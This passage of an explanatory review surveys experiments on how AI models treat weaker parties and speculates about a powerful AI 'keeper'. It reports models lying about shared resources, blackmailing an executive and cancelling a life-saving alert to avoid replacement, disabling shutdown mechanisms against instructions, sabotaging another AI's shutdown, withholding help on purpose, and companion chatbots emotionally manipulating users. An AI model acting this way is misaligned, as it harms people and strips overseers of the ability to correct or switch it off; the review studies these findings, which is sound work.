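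Kings that could lie misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models in the table usually understated it so that the peasants would take less. Lying didn't make the pool collapse significantly sooner, but it left the payoffs less equal.

The models might have been imitating kings from their training data. Borah checked this by replacing the titles with letters in runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the results hardly changed. A more serious limitation is that the peasants are copies of the model playing the king, and that model might treat people differently.

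Leadership alone doesn't seem to cause the trouble. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim and found that groups with elected leaders did best. Those leaders could propose a plan and argue for it, but each agent still chose its own catch, whereas Borah's kings could take what they wanted.

### Generosity to someone who cannot refuse

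Economists use a simpler test called the dictator game. One player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result, so a purely selfish player would give nothing. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. If a model offered half in the ultimatum game but much less in the dictator game, that would suggest its generosity depended on the other player's power.

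Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly in the dictator game than human players usually do. That is encouraging only if the behaviour is stable, and *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that slight changes in a prompt's wording can significantly affect models' decisions. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), where models had $5 to $15 to divide, those that reason at length before answering gave more when the researchers induced sadness in them. Other models responded less consistently.

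Another problem with these games is that a model has no use for the money. Giving away $50 leaves it no worse off, so its answer may show only what it has learned a decent person would say.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested whether AI agents help one another when they lose nothing by it. Researchers explicitly told the agents to cooperate, but some still failed to help. More capable models sometimes helped less, and the agents' private reasoning suggested that they often withheld help on purpose. A tiny reward for helping changed the behaviour of models that understood the task but wouldn't cooperate.

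This result partly supports Greenblatt's hope that even slight concern for people would be enough to save them, because a very small motive made a large difference. But the agents needed that motive, so an AI without one might not save everyone even if doing so took almost no effort.

### Deciding who goes when there is too little

A keeper may have to decide how many people to support when resources run short. Rehm tested a version of this decision by shrinking the lake until its catch could no longer feed five agents. The others could survive if the group removed a member early, and the agents often wrote laws to do so. But they rarely passed a law if the ballot preview named the agent it would remove. In the unmodified game, nearly all the agents starved. Even in runs with laws, fewer than one agent in five was left on average.

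Rehm then took a law from one of these games and changed only its details. When the ballot named an agent that the law would remove immediately, 8.3 percent of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen in a later round and the ballot named nobody, support rose to 54.7 percent. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote on the delayed law, so most of them had noticed it.

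The members were AI agents, so this doesn't show how models would vote on people. But a keeper that wanted fewer people wouldn't have to name anyone either. It could limit births, or announce that it would stop supplying part of the world in ten years. If it behaved like these models, it might accept such a policy much more readily than an order to kill a particular person.

The voters gave more weight to procedure than to what happened to the removed agent. Support for removing another agent fell by 10 percentage points when they were told it would not survive, and by 28 points when they were told that removal required evidence of an offence and a prior warning, neither of which they had. Similar respect for rules might help people under a powerful AI that kept them alive, but only if it still followed the rules when they became inconvenient.

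Giving the agents a reserve of 100 units at the start helped more than any of this. With that reserve, Rehm's agents almost stopped proposing removals. Eleven of 40 runs reached the end without starvation, compared with one in 40 before, and ten of those eleven kept all five members. This is consistent with the idea that an AI would spare people if it had more than enough for everyone. But the agents were sharing a reserve that belonged to all of them, whereas an AI keeping people alive would be giving up its own resources.

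### What models say a life is worth

Several of the earlier arguments depend on what an AI values for its own sake. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tries to measure this. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then calculated the values that best fitted the answers. They argue that the models have coherent value systems and are not just repeating biases from training.

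Some of those values were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's. No developer would have chosen those values, but a future keeper that really held values like these might protect some people and neglect others.

However, the method forces the model to pick one group even if it regards both as equally important, so a slight tendency to pick the same group can look like a preference. Asking each question in both orders cancels out a habit of picking the first option, but not other small biases, such as a reaction to a particular word.

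A small bias can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose the model's answers fit a formula in which saving *N* lives in a country is worth *a* × ln *N* + *b*, where *a* measures how much the number of lives matters and *b* is a bonus for the country. If one country's bonus is 0.5 higher and *a* is 1, each life there counts as about 1.6 lives elsewhere. If *a* is only 0.2, the same difference makes each life there count as about 12. A ratio of ten to one might therefore mean that the model gives little weight to the number of lives, rather than that it has a strong bias against Americans.

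The answers may also depend heavily on context. Rehm asked agents to vote on their own removal when there was too little food, and 34 percent voted for it. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised that to 91 percent, while a sentence about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Rehm concludes that "there is almost no stable disposition to discover".

That conclusion may be too strong, since people also answer differently when reminded of their duties, and we still think they have values. But a single number probably can't describe how much a model values its own existence when one sentence changes its answer so much. A superintelligence might have more settled values than present models do, and we can't learn from these experiments what those values would be.

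### A model's survival against a person's life

In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that gave sixteen models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every major developer in the study sometimes blackmailed the executive. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room in life-threatening conditions, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models canceled it at least some of the time.

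The experimenters designed these situations to make harm tempting, leaving the model few alternatives and putting the useful secret in front of it. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. A model might also have been acting out a story it had identified as fictional. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it described the situation as real, compared with 6.5 percent where it described the situation as a test, which weakens that explanation.

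These models may not want to survive the way an animal does. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) suggests that models learn both cooperation and coercion from human writing, and may copy coercive strategies when the stakes are high and they have few other options. On this view, a model that blackmails someone may be copying what people in stories often do when threatened. If a future AI's hostility to people were only a learned habit, developers might be able to train it to behave differently, but until they did, the habit could be just as deadly as a real desire to survive.

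Later tests gave mixed results. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever behaved this way in its tests, but also that the model often wrote that it suspected a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real situations. Manuel Herrador's PacifAIst benchmark (2025) tested eight models on 700 scenarios in which an AI's interests conflicted with people's safety. The models put people first in roughly 79 to 90 percent of their answers. These were answers to written questions, and a model may not act the way it answers.

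Models sometimes resist being switched off even when the stakes are trivial. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that several models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in some conditions up to 97 percent of the time. They did this even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This fits the idea of instrumental convergence, since a model can't finish its task once it has been switched off. Rehm also cites work by Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026), in which models sabotaged an operator's shutdown of another AI when they had nothing material to lose.

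These findings are evidence that present models sometimes put their own continuation, or an unfinished task, ahead of what people want. They are weaker evidence about an AI that keeps people alive and that nobody can switch off. It would not need to kill anyone to avoid being shut down, so it would lack one of the main motives in these tests.

### Apps that profit when people stay

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. The companies that run them make money by keeping users, so they have an incentive to sustain the relationship. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who chats with an app and then says goodbye. Human coders sorted the apps' replies into six kinds of emotional manipulation. Some replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, and others pressed the user to answer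 one more question.

In experiments, such replies kept people talking after they had said goodbye, mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The same tactics also made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app. A company that pressures people to stay therefore gets more minutes of use today but may lose users later. The researchers found no manipulation on Flourish, an app for mental wellbeing.

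The incentive to keep users talking belongs to the company rather than the chatbot. Its developers might have told the chatbot to discourage goodbyes, or they might have trained it to produce longer conversations without realising how it would do so. These apps therefore can't show what an AI would want for itself, but they do show how a conflict of interest arises between a party that wants people to stay and the people themselves. The company and the user both gain while she is enjoying the conversation, but only the company gains if she keeps talking when she would rather go to bed.

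The long-term effects of these products on people are less clear. De Freitas and other colleagues have found that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least for a while. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025. Those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

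Users also have more power than people under a keeper would have. They can delete the app, warn their friends or complain to a regulator, so companies have to persuade them to stay, whereas a keeper could physically prevent people from leaving.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments puts a model in charge of people whose lives it can improve or worsen over a long period. The weaker parties are other AI agents, imaginary people or users who can leave. So we don't know how well a model's behaviour towards another copy of itself predicts how it would treat a human.

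The central claim about welfare, that an AI which gains from people's work or company may support them only up to the point where more support stops benefiting it, also remains untested. Researchers could test a mild version with present models by letting one agent set the rations of others whose output stops rising once rations reach a certain level. They could see whether the agent gives the others more than that when it has food to spare, and then whether it keeps feeding them after it is offered replacements that need less food.

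It is much harder to test whether an AI's concern for people would survive as it became more capable, or turn into concern for something that only resembles people. Researchers can compare successive models, but people can still retrain or switch off each one. To find out how an AI behaves when nobody can stop it, somebody would have to give it enough power that nobody could stop it, and then nobody could end the experiment if the result was bad.
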